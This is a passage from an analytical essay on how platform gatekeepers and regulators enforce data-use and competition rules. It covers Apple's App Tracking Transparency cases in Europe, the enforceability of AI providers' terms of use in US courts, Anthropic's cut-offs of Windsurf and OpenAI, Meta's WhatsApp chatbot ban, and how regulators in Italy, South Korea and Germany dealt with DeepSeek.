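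Apple reportedly made a private threat to enforce its rules against Uber, the taxi app. According to a New York Times article from April 2017, Uber had been fingerprinting iPhones to recognise them even after someone had deleted the app and wiped the device. Uber wanted to catch drivers who used the same phone to open many fake accounts. It knew that Apple forbade fingerprinting and hid the code from phones near Apple's headquarters, but Apple staff elsewhere found it. In early 2015 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told his Uber counterpart, Travis Kalanick, that Apple would remove the app from the App Store unless Uber stopped.

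Kalanick agreed, and Uber changed its app. In 2017 the company said that it still recognised devices to prevent fraud, in a way that Apple's rules allowed. The threat worked on Uber and did almost no harm to its passengers. But it could not have deterred other developers, because hardly anyone outside the two companies knew about it for two years. Fingerprinting continued elsewhere, and in 2021 researchers found Umeng's shared identifier.

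### How Anthropic cut off Windsurf and OpenAI

In June 2025 Windsurf, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool, said that Anthropic had withdrawn most of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also cited a shortage of computing capacity.

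Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking a term, so Windsurf had no forbidden conduct to correct. Claude returned to the product after the deal with OpenAI fell through and another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July. In the meantime, Windsurf had to find capacity elsewhere, and its users lost a service through no fault of their own.

Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard practice in the industry. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

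Anthropic's cut-off ended OpenAI's general use of the API, but outsiders cannot tell whether it changed how OpenAI developed its models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a week later, so the sanction came too late to affect that model much. Anthropic kept access open for safety tests, so it at least avoided blocking research that benefits the public.

Both cases show that cutting off a customer is much easier than proving a breach. Windsurf lost most of its access without being accused of anything, and Anthropic did not have to convince a court before cutting off OpenAI. The sanction is therefore fast, but it leaves a wrongly accused customer with little protection.

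### Are the largest developers treated more gently?

In January 2026, Apple and Google faced a test of whether they would remove a very popular app. People had been using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children without their consent, and sharing them on Musk's social network X. This case and the "nudify" apps case concern content rules, not data use. They still help show how willing a gatekeeper is to act, because the images were public and nobody had to inspect a server to find the breach.

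On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both apps until X had dealt with the violations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Apple, Google Pressured to Ban Musk's X, Grok Apps*. The senators wrote that ignoring X's behaviour "would make a mockery of your moderation practices". They contrasted the companies' inaction with how quickly they had removed some other apps, as the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* sets out. (Those removals followed pressure from the government, which raises separate questions.)

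Apple left both apps in its store and made no public threat. Its reply to the senators, dated 30 January, became public in April, when NBC News obtained it. The letter describes these steps:

1. Apple found both X and Grok in violation of its guidelines.
2. The developers submitted new versions. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not.
3. Apple rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app without further changes.
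4. The developer made more changes, and Apple approved a later version.

MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes the letter's account of the rejection and the warning, and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* confirms that Apple made the threat privately. The letter covers only Apple, so it does not show whether Google made a similar threat.

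The threat produced changes, but it is less certain that they were enough, because the only finding that the apps complied is Apple's own. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a confusing series of new restrictions, some of which users could easily get around. Apple also kept Grok available for download while the app was, by Apple's own account, in breach.

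Apple's approach is defensible, because removing X would have cut off new users who wanted it for news or conversation, while people who already had either app could have kept using it. A rejected update and a credible threat put pressure on the developer with much less harm to everyone else. But a small developer whose app produced such images would be unlikely to get several rounds of discussion. Apple terminated more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse last year, while Facebook, Uber and xAI all kept their public apps in the store. This contrast suggests that large developers get more chances, but does not prove this, because the offences were different.

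Apple's store carried dozens of nudify apps and even directed people to them, although most were not made by powerful companies. Poor detection explains this better than fear of the developers does. The consequences were serious. The Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites a middle school where AI-generated nude photos of students had circulated, and quotes a pupil who said classmates were scared to come to school.

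A gatekeeper would probably be slower still to act against a large developer over a data-use term. Grok's images caused public outrage within days, and senators wrote to the stores. If a popular app's servers ignored users' refusals to share data with an AI company, there would be no images to pass around and little outside pressure. A gatekeeper can commit itself in advance by publishing how many days a developer has to fix each kind of breach and what happens after that. Once a case is closed, it should also publish what it did, because a private warning may persuade one company, but other developers can respond only to penalties they know about.

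### Would a court enforce AI terms?

If a customer keeps the outputs and moves to another provider, closing the customer's account achieves little, and the original provider may want to sue. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that it might well lose under American law. They had found no model company that had gone to court for money or an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) over a breach of its terms of use. Companies had suspended accounts, and Meta had sent takedown notices over copies of its Llama model before giving up.

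A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission, including people who never signed a contract. But American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office gives the example of a user asking an AI system for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style. The system determines the rhymes and the words, so nobody owns a copyright in the poem. If any person could claim one, it would be the user who added something creative, not the provider. Copyright in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that control how it responds, is also doubtful, because an automated process sets them and they are purely functional.

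The provider can invoke the customer's contractual promise not to train a competing model. Henderson and Lemley accept that most American courts will treat terms of use as a contract if the customer had reasonable notice of them. Asking people to click "I agree" is usually enough, but a link they can easily overlook is not. A company that collects public material without logging in may never have agreed to the terms.

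**Conflict with copyright law.** A claim under a valid contract can still fail, because federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. The lyrics site Genius sued Google for displaying lyrics that Genius's users had transcribed. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it relied on its terms of use. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim as an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation "almost exactly the same scenario", since the provider would be using a contract to control the copying of text it does not own.

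Courts disagree about whether copyright law overrides contract terms like these. An influential 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, held that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only those who agree to it. Many courts follow that decision, and a provider would have a better chance in them. But in 2024 William Alsup, a judge in California, dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, which had copied public posts from X's site. Alsup objected that X was using terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people to create a private copyright system. A model provider's ban on competitors is open to the same objection, and judges may also notice that many providers trained their own models on other people's work and defended this as fair use.

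A company can generally choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when it supplies a customer on condition that the customer not compete with it. A provider therefore takes less legal risk by closing a rival's account than by asking a judge to enforce the ban on competing.

A provider that wins on all these points still has to show what the breach cost it. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 for a million answers and uses them to train a rival product. The provider has received its full price for the answers. To claim lost sales, it would have to separate the effect of those answers from that of the rival's own engineering and data, a question on which American officials and people familiar with Chinese developers disagree. If the customer has passed the answers to another company, the contract does not bind that company. A small customer may also be unable to pay damages.

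Henderson and Lemley expect terms against harmful uses to hold up better in court than terms against competition. A ban on using a model to impersonate real people protects something other than control over copying, so a court is less likely to treat it as disguised copyright. The same reasoning should apply to data-use terms that protect people's privacy. Alsup accepted that copyright law does not override state privacy laws, though X's claims did not qualify because they were about selling data.

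Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic has since tested part of the argument. Reddit sued in California state court, claiming among other things that Anthropic had broken Reddit's user agreement by copying posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). She held that the agreement's limits on commercial scraping went beyond copyright, and that one of the claims concerned the privacy rights of Reddit's users.

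This weakens the broadest version of Henderson and Lemley's argument, especially since Thompson sits in the same federal district as Alsup. However, the ruling decided which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic broke the agreement or owes anything. The ruling also helps data platforms more than model providers, because Reddit can point to its users' privacy, while a provider trying to stop distillation mainly wants to stop a competitor.

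Anthropic was in an awkward position because, if it had persuaded the court that Reddit's contract claims were really copyright claims, distillers could have used the same argument against Anthropic's own terms. Henderson and Lemley had predicted this difficulty. They suggest it may also explain why Google has not sued the AI companies that reportedly copy YouTube videos, since a company that depends on scraping has reasons not to strengthen terms against it.

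A negotiated licence may be easier to enforce than terms that everyone has to accept. Fastcase, a legal publisher, has sued the AI company Alexi over a licence to its database of court decisions. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), Fastcase alleges that the licence limited how Alexi could use the data and that Alexi trained and ran a competing commercial product on it. Alexi denied any breach. Judge Alsup's objection to mass terms would carry less weight here, because he expressly distinguished such terms from contracts between two sophisticated companies.

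Laws against bypassing technical protections are unlikely to fill the gap. In December 2025, a New York judge ruled that OpenAI had not violated them by ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should not copy but cannot block them from copying (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). Henderson and Lemley doubt that these laws would help model providers either, because providers give their outputs freely to customers and hold no copyright in them.

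None of these cases tests a provider's ban on training with its outputs. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* points out that Anthropic's accusations against Chinese companies rest on its terms of service, not on anything clearly illegal. In February Anthropic called for coordinated action by companies and policymakers. In June it accused Alibaba of the largest campaign yet to extract Claude's capabilities and urged Congress to penalise such extraction, according to KFBK News Radio's *U.S. AI Giant Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Extracting Claude Capabilities* (2026). A company confident of winning under existing law would have less need for a new one, although a judgment against a company in China would be hard to collect anyway.

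For now, a model provider should treat its contract mainly as a basis for refusing service. It can improve its chances in court by recording each customer's acceptance of the terms, and by signing written contracts with large customers that state how they may use outputs and what they will pay for a breach. Fixing the sum in advance would reduce the problem of proving damages, though a court might refuse to enforce a sum out of proportion to the likely loss.

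### What a fair appeal needs

A wrongly accused customer is unlikely to have the time or money to sue, so an appeal to the gatekeeper may be its only remedy. Large developers can talk to Apple's executives, as Uber did, but a small one, such as the developer of Tenkobo, may only get the same rejection again.

The customer needs to know which term it supposedly broke, which account and dates are involved, and what evidence would clear it. An insurer accused only of "suspicious activity" cannot respond, but if it is told that "between 3 and 10 May, this account sent 50,000 requests with nearly identical instructions", it has a chance to show that it was processing claims. The provider can describe this conduct without revealing its detection thresholds, which it can reasonably keep secret because distillers would use them to stay just below the limit.

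Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal and look at evidence the detector did not use, such as the product in which the customer uses the answers. For an app that sends data to an AI model, the developer could provide server records of a few test requests in which the user had refused permission.

Appeals also need a deadline, because a business can fail while it waits. Until the decision, the provider could let the customer continue serving existing users at its usual volume but block new accounts and sudden increases. A distiller would get some more answers during this period, so the provider should allow less when the evidence is strong or the customer has already used false identities. If the appeal succeeds, the provider should restore full access and tell any company it shared the accusation with.

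Even an accurate appeal process fails customers who never use it. Suppose the provider suspends all the accounts flagged in the earlier example, 9,900 honest ones and 9,000 that belong to distillers. Its reviewers clear 95% of the honest customers who appeal and wrongly clear 10% of the distillers:

| Who appeals | Honest accounts still suspended | Distillers' accounts restored |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 495 | 900 |
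| Half of the honest customers and all the distillers | About 5,200 | 900 |

In the second row, perfect reviewers would restore only about 250 more honest accounts, because the other 4,950 never appealed. Some of those customers may have missed the notice or found it easier to switch to another provider. The provider would do more good by asking for an explanation before it suspends anyone, and by making the appeal free and simple.

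A low number of successful appeals is therefore poor evidence that a detector works well. To estimate how often the detector is wrong, the provider could have reviewers examine a random sample of uncontested suspensions. If 30 out of 100 were mistakes, the provider should stop suspending accounts based on that detector alone and contact the other customers it had flagged.

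## Stopping the gatekeeper from favouring itself

A gatekeeper that can cut off developers can use that power against competitors, or write rules that burden competitors more than itself. Competition authorities in France, Italy, Germany and Poland have all acted against Apple over the design of ATT. As a result, apps in five EU countries now have to use a more neutral prompt, but Apple's own advertising still does not need one. AI makes the problem harder because many companies that set terms for AI developers also sell their own AI products.

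### Why Apple's own ads need no ATT prompt

Apple sells advertising in its App Store and personalises it with data from its own services. It doesn't use the IDFA for this or combine its data with other companies' data, so under its own definition it doesn't track anyone. Where it asks for consent, it uses a different screen, the Personalized Ads prompt. *ATT vs. Personalized Ads* (Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that until September 2021 Apple didn't ask for consent and showed users its personalised ads by default.

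The same rule formally applies to everyone, but it puts little burden on a company that, like Apple, has plenty of its own data.

Apple may also gain if apps rely less on advertising, because it often takes a commission when users pay for an app but generally gets no share of its ad revenue, as PPC Land (2026) reports from the German case. Kesler's finding that hardly any apps switched to charging users suggests that Apple gained little this way, but the complaint about unequal treatment doesn't depend on that gain.

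### The cases against Apple

| Country | Outcome | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| France | €150 million fine, March 2025 | ATT made consent needlessly complicated and hurt smaller publishers |
| Italy | €98.6 million fine, December 2025 | Developers had to ask users for consent twice |
| Germany | Binding commitments, August 2026, with no fine and no finding of infringement | Apple's prompts steered users towards its own ads and away from other companies' |
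| Poland | Binding commitments, October 2026 | Other publishers needed an extra consent that Apple's ads did not |
| Romania | Case still open in August 2026 | Authority had not announced a decision by then |

France's Autorité de la concurrence (2025) found that Apple dominates the distribution of iPhone apps for both publishers and consumers. It accepted that Apple may set rules to protect its customers' data. But it held that ATT was neither necessary nor proportionate for that purpose, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

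The French objection concerns the overlap between ATT and the GDPR. The GDPR already required publishers to tell users what they would do with their data and get their consent. Apple's prompt gave publishers only a sentence or two to explain this, so they usually had to show their own consent screen as well. Users then had to agree twice to be tracked, while a single refusal was enough to prevent it. If 60 out of 100 people agree to the first request and three-quarters of those agree to the second, the publisher can track 45.

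The Italian authority objected to the same double request. It fined Apple for abusing a dominant position in the market for platforms that distribute iPhone apps, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

Germany started from unequal treatment. German law lets the Bundeskartellamt ban certain conduct by companies that it has declared to be of "paramount significance for competition across markets", which it did with Apple in 2023. In February 2025 it set out three preliminary concerns:

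- Apple's definition of tracking left out its own practice of combining data across its services.
- Other companies' apps might have to show up to four consent dialogues in a row, while Apple's showed at most two.
- The dialogues encouraged users to say yes to Apple and no to everyone else.

By the end of the case, the authority objected to the design of the prompts and the duplicated requests, but not to ATT itself. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said that Apple may protect users beyond the legal minimum but must not treat its own offerings better than its competitors'.

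Apple rejected this assessment but offered commitments, which the authority made binding on 13 August 2026. The authority closed the case without a formal finding of infringement, so a publisher that sues Apple will probably still have to prove one. *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach* (2026), a press release from ZAW, the German advertising federation and one of the complainants, nevertheless describes the outcome as a clear finding of infringement and a basis for damages claims.

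Poland's competition authority, UOKiK, announced an investigation in December 2021 and brought charges in November 2025. UOKiK asked in *Is Apple restricting competition?* (2025) whether Apple was imposing unfair terms under the guise of protecting data. It issued a commitment decision on 19 October 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Apple must use clearer, neutral notices for its own apps and other developers' apps, and appoint an independent liaison officer to handle publishers' complaints in Polish or English. Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026) reports that Apple has two months to comply once the decision is final.

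It is less clear whether Apple reached an agreement with the Romanian authority. In August 2026 the news site HotNews still listed Romania among the countries investigating Apple (Barză (2026), in *Apple va aplica o serie de modificări la o funcție de iPhone*). A month later, Apple included Romania among the countries where it said legal requirements made the new prompt compulsory. That suggests an agreement, but Apple did not name the authorities it had reached agreements with.

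### What Germany made Apple change

The German commitments specify what the prompt may look like and what developers may add to it. Apple's notice to developers, which Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, describes in detail, shows how it has carried them out:

| Feature | Old ATT prompt | New ATT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the app asks to do | "Track" the user | "Link your app activity with data from other companies' apps", websites or offline sources |
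| Warning symbol | A raised hand | None |
| Button for refusing | "Ask App Not to Track" | "Reject" |
| Developer's explanation | One or two sentences | Up to 4,000 characters, with bold type and bullet points |
| Further details | None | An optional button that opens a second page |
| Asking again | Not after a refusal | After a year, whatever the first answer |

Users can still switch off all such requests in the phone's settings, which also prevents the yearly repeat.

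The new wording is more precise about what happens to the data, and the sample prompt warns that the app may share information with data brokers. "Reject" is plainer than the old button label, but it implies more protection than the phone provides, because tapping it still blocks only the IDFA.

Apple also has to make its own prompt match the new ATT prompt more closely, including the order of the buttons. The old ATT prompt put the refusal first, while Apple's own prompt put it last, which the commentator Nick Heer found particularly damning (quoted by Tsai, 2026, in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*). Most of the changes affect the ATT prompt, however, and 9to5Mac described the wording changes to Apple's prompt as minor clarifications that would not alter its effect.

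The commitments give publishers three ways to handle the overlap with the GDPR. A German newspaper app that wants to show personalised ads could:

1. **Use one prompt for both consents.** The newspaper puts the main legal information in its 4,000 characters and the detailed settings behind the extra button. "Allow" or "Reject" then counts for both.
2. **Keep its own consent screen and link the two.** Apple's prompt can mention that the reader has already consented under data protection law. If the reader refuses on the newspaper's screen, the newspaper may not go on to show Apple's prompt.
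3. **Keep two separate requests.** Nothing changes except the design of Apple's prompt.

The first option is simplest for readers but risky for the newspaper. If the combined request includes advertising based on the newspaper's own data, readers who reject it would also be refusing that advertising. A publisher with many registered readers may therefore prefer to keep asking twice.

An independent trustee will monitor Apple, mediate disputes with publishers and report to the Bundeskartellamt. Publishers can complain directly to the trustee, which consults the authority about any dispute it can't resolve. The commitments last seven years from the date Apple implements them.

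In March 2026, after the authority asked for comments on Apple's offer, the industry associations rejected it and called for a ban, according to ZAW's *ATTF Proceedings Against Apple* (2026). After the decision, they complained that many publishers would still have to show two prompts and that Apple could still use some data without asking anyone. The second complaint is harder to answer, because the remedy makes the two prompts more alike but does not require Apple to show one whenever it combines data across its own services.

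### Where the new prompt applies

Apple released the new prompt in late October 2026 with iOS 27.2, an iPhone software update, according to the release coverage quoted by Tsai (2026) in *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2*. Apple had four months from receiving the German decision and met that deadline weeks early. The release does not establish that Apple has kept every commitment, and the trustee will check this over the coming years.

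The German decision covers only users whose App Store billing address and device are both in Germany, but Apple has made the new prompt compulsory for apps distributed in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and optional in the rest of the EU. Developers elsewhere keep the old prompt.

French users got the new prompt nineteen months after France fined Apple. As in Amazon's GDPR case, a binding requirement brought about a change in practice that a fine alone had not. The change also took a long time. The German authority opened its case in June 2022, and publishers had worked with the old prompt for five and a half years by the time the new one appeared.

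### How much the wording matters

Baviskar and colleagues tested the two old prompts on 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain. The polling company YouGov randomly showed each person a prompt in the style of either ATT or Apple's Personalized Ads screen. Some people saw a request from Apple, and others saw one from Nike, Facebook or another familiar brand. Each person then said whether they would agree.

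Only 13% of people agreed when shown the ATT prompt, while 25% agreed when shown Apple's own prompt, a gap of 12.4 percentage points. The gap was larger, at 15.1 points, among people who said they liked personalised ads. The type of company asking made little difference to the gap, so it came from the prompt rather than from people's trust in Apple.

The ATT prompt also misled some people. It raised by 9.2 percentage points the share who thought that agreeing would give the app access to their location. That supports the German authority's objection to the word "tracking", which many people may associate with following someone's movements.

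Two of the five researchers work for Meta and have a financial interest in it, and a third has consulted for it. Meta lost a great deal of advertising data because of ATT. The researchers say Meta did not fund the study, and the random assignment makes it hard to dismiss a gap of this size. But participants were answering a survey rather than making choices on their own phones. In Kraft and colleagues' American data, 36% of the people whom real apps asked agreed to tracking, nearly three times the survey's rate. The gap between the prompts is therefore more informative than the survey's percentage for either one.

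We can't predict from the experiment what will happen in Germany. The two old prompts differed in wording, layout and button order, so the results don't show which difference mattered. The 4,000 characters may also help publishers less than they hope. Baviskar and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which showing people an extra explanation before the ATT prompt had no significant effect on their answers.

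The 25% rate is not necessarily the right one either, because Apple's own prompt encouraged people to agree. The Bundeskartellamt says it aims for a free decision rather than more consent. A researcher could measure the new prompt's effect by comparing Germany with Britain, where the old prompt remains. The share of all users whom apps can track would again be a better measure than the opt-in rate.

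### What Apple collects in its own store

Apple's exemption would matter less if Apple collected little data itself. In *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store*, Leith (2026) tested this at Trinity College Dublin by recording what an iPhone's App Store app exchanged with Apple's servers. The test user refused to share data whenever the phone offered a choice, turned off personalised ads, and then searched for apps.

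Apple's servers stored numerous cookies on the phone, many of which identified or probably identified the user's account. The servers also received records of the apps and ads the user viewed, the buttons they pressed and the searches they made, with identifiers linking these records to the person and the device. Apple never asked the user to consent to any of this, and Leith found no way to opt out.

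EU law allows a company to store data on a phone without consent only if that is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Leith tested whether the App Store met this standard by blocking all but one of the cookies, along with the connections that reported the user's activity. The user could still search for, install and open apps. This is good evidence that the App Store does not need most of the data for its basic functions, though some of it may serve other functions, such as settings or fraud prevention.

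Leith's complaint about advertising is more debatable. After the user turned off personalised ads, a search for "skin cancer app" still produced an ad for an app that checks moles. Leith argues that Apple used health data for advertising without consent. Apple could reply that it can match an ad to a search without building a profile of the person. But the search reveals something sensitive, and Apple's servers received it with the user's identity attached.

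The main test used one jailbroken iPhone 8 running iOS 16.7, so newer software may behave differently. Leith, who is not a lawyer, concludes only that Apple may be violating EU rules. None of the behaviour Leith reports would break ATT, because ATT concerns data from more than one company.

### Apple's defence

Mendes (2026) reports in *iOS 27.2 lets developers use an alternative App Tracking Transparency prompt* that Apple has always denied favouring itself and says it holds itself to the same strict privacy standards. Apple has a reasonable argument for treating the two kinds of advertising differently. People searching Apple's store know they are dealing with Apple, but they may have no idea that a weather app passes their data to dozens of companies they have never heard of.

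Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* quotes a statement in which Apple called the old prompt "clear, easy-to-understand and effective" and said that Germany's data protection authorities agreed. Those authorities view ATT favourably, partly because not all publishers obey the law, but they also told the Bundeskartellamt that data protection law does not require ATT. Their views, as reported in the German case, concern ATT as a policy, so they offer less support for the wording and symbols that the Bundeskartellamt objected to.

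Apple added that the commitments allow it to keep offering ATT in Europe. It had warned that it might have to withdraw ATT there, which would have returned the IDFA to apps that had lost it. A regulator can require a gatekeeper to treat everyone equally, but the gatekeeper can often comply by protecting users less. Apple mostly changed the prompt for everyone else, although it could have achieved equality by showing a strict prompt before its own personalised ads.

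Heer's reaction suggests that this need not harm users. Heer thinks the changes are mostly very good because the new prompt explains tracking on a full screen instead of in a small box with almost no information.

### When Meta banned rival chatbots from WhatsApp

WhatsApp's Business API lets companies exchange messages with their customers. An airline can use it to send boarding passes. Until January 2026 an AI company could also use it to offer a chatbot that people messaged like any other contact, and OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way.

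In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the terms of WhatsApp's API to exclude companies whose main offering on the app is a general-purpose AI assistant. An airline could still use a model to answer questions about luggage, because the AI is incidental to its business. ChatGPT had to leave WhatsApp by 15 January 2026, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed.

Meta said that it had built the API for businesses to serve their customers, and that chatbots were straining its systems. The strain may have been real, since people can send a chatbot far more messages than they send an airline. But Meta could have dealt with it without excluding anyone, by limiting each company's traffic or charging enough to cover the cost of handling it.

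The ban controls who may use the API rather than what they do with data, so it is not strictly a data-use term. But Meta imposed it through the same kind of contract and could enforce it the same way, by cutting off access.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating whether Meta had abused its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It widened the case to cover the new terms. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the ban during the investigation, because the ban might harm rivals in ways a later decision could not repair. Meta disputed the order but exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban.

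The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order temporary access for rivals there too. In March Meta offered to let general-purpose chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for twelve months, for a fee. The Commission said it would consider how the offer affected the proposed order and its wider investigation.

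The effect of such a fee depends on its size. If Meta charged 5 cents for each message a chatbot sent, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the chatbot's owner about €30 a month. That is more than many people would pay for an assistant, and a company offering a free one could not afford it. Meta AI would have no comparable cost, because any fee Meta charged it would stay within Meta.

The Italian order came about two months after Meta announced its ban, before existing chatbots had to leave. By contrast, France fined Apple almost four years after ATT began. An authority can prevent the damage before finishing its case if it is willing to issue a temporary order on incomplete evidence. Speed matters more for chatbots than for consent prompts, because people who get used to Meta AI while its rivals are absent may not switch back.

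### Model providers that compete with their customers

A company that builds a product on another company's model depends on a supplier that may sell the same kind of product. Anthropic supplied Claude to Windsurf, for example, while selling its own coding tool, Claude Code. When Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's access, it gave plausible reasons, including a shortage of capacity, but Windsurf's users also became potential customers for Claude Code.

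The providers' bans on building competing products are one-sided too, because a provider is generally free to enter its customers' markets. A start-up could spend a year showing that people will pay for an AI tool that drafts planning applications, then find its provider selling one. The provider could do this without training on the start-up's data, because it could learn a lot just from seeing which customers' traffic was growing.

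Price can have the same effect as a ban. Suppose a start-up's coding tool uses $30 of model access per customer each month at the provider's list price, and the provider sells its own tool, which uses the same amount of model access, for $20 a month. If the start-up matches that price, it loses $10 a month on every customer before paying any staff. The provider may still make a profit, because running the model can cost it much less than the list price. The terms would not look discriminatory, because every outside customer pays the same list price.

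App stores have a similar conflict. Apple polices what apps send to other companies' AI models, but has not made clear whether the same rule covers its own Siri AI.

### Three checks on a gatekeeper

These cases suggest three checks that a gatekeeper should pass before others trust it to enforce a data-use term.

A gatekeeper should review its own product as though an outside developer had submitted it. Applying identically worded rules to both is not enough, as Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) shows. It is better to base the rules on what happens to the user. If the gatekeeper and an outside developer both use someone's activity in one service to choose ads in another, both should ask for permission, even if one of them owns both services. If the gatekeeper has a good reason to treat its own product differently, it can make an exception and defend it publicly.

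**Published reasons.** A gatekeeper should state what harm a rule prevents and why a narrower rule would not prevent it. Meta's explanation doesn't show why a narrower rule would have failed, since a traffic limit would also have protected its systems. Publishing reasons in advance makes it harder for a gatekeeper to invent new ones when a rival complains. A model provider could publish how it will divide capacity in a shortage, for instance by reducing the capacity for its own products and for its customers by the same percentage. A customer in Windsurf's position could then check whether the provider had followed its policy.

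An independent monitor needs to be able to see how the gatekeeper treats itself. The German trustee can check much of Apple's compliance by looking at two prompts on a phone. A trustee for a model provider would need internal records, because outside customers can measure the speed and price they get but not what the provider's own products get. The trustee would compare prices, response times, usage limits and the dates on which outside customers and the provider's own products got access to a new model.

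| Check | ATT before the German case | Meta's WhatsApp ban | Model providers' bans on competing products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for its own products | In wording, but with little effect on Apple | No: Meta AI stayed | No: the provider may compete with its customers |
| Published reasons | Yes for asking consent, but weak for the difference between the prompts | Partly: a narrower rule would have met the stated aim | Partly: stopping distillation justifies only some of the bans |
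| Outside monitoring | None dedicated to it | None until competition authorities stepped in | None dedicated to it |

A model provider could not apply the first check literally to its ban on distillation, because it is entitled to train on its own model's answers. It could still limit the ban to training rival models, let customers build other competing products, and have an outsider confirm that it enforces the ban as strictly against its business partners as against its rivals.

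## Dividing the work between gatekeepers and regulators

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot app disappeared from app stores in Italy and South Korea, but the company quickly made major changes to how it handled users' data only in South Korea. When Berlin's regulator asked Apple and Google to block the app in Germany, both refused. App stores are better used to check what they can see, while regulators handle anything that needs inspection powers or a binding order. This division also needs safeguards, because a government can press a store to remove an app without having to justify the removal in court.

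### DeepSeek in three countries

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its chatbot topped the download chart in Apple's US App Store. The company runs both the app and the model, so users' questions go directly to its servers in China.

Italy's Garante asked DeepSeek about its data practices on 28 January. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy, was not subject to EU law, and had withdrawn its app from the Italian stores. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* notes that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores by 30 January. That day the Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. People who had already registered could still use the service, according to Romano.

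South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, also began by asking questions. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the regulator found DeepSeek had passed prompts to a Chinese cloud company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, without users' consent. On 15 February DeepSeek suspended downloads at the regulator's recommendation. By the time it resumed them on 28 April, it had let users opt out of training, published a privacy policy in Korean, added an age check and stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine.

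| | Italy | South Korea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator did | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Recommended a suspension of downloads and inspected the service | Asked DeepSeek to comply or withdraw, then notified the stores |
| What happened in the stores | DeepSeek withdrew the app | DeepSeek withdrew the app for about ten weeks | Apple and Google kept the app |
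| Existing users | Kept access | Kept access | Kept access |
| Change in data practices | A new privacy notice for Europe and, after four months, an EU representative | Training opt-out, age check, no more prompts to Volcano Engine | The same changes as in Italy; data still goes to China |

DeepSeek's app left the stores in both Italy and South Korea, so its removal can't explain why the company changed so much more in South Korea. Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons. The Korean regulator had previously ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, in a case involving the payment service Kakao Pay. South Korea had tightened its rules on foreign companies' local representatives. The country may also have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country. The tighter rules explain little, because they came only in April, after DeepSeek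 had made most of its changes. DeepSeek also had fewer than 200 employees and was facing a dozen regulators at once, so a lack of staff may explain some of its slowness in Europe.

The Korean regulator also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already passed to another company. DeepSeek agreed, but the transfer makes deletion as hard to verify as it was with Cambridge Analytica. The regulator planned to inspect DeepSeek at least twice a year.

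One European order did work quickly. On 21 May 2025 Greece's regulator ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires, and a week later the company reported that it had. Anyone can check whether a company has a representative, but it is harder to tell whether Europeans can keep their conversations out of DeepSeek's training data. Christakis and Raj found no clear opt-out for them in the company's December 2025 privacy policy, but Christakis quotes one from the same policy in *DeepSeek and the China data question* and asks how regulators could check that it works.

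### What Berlin asked the stores to decide

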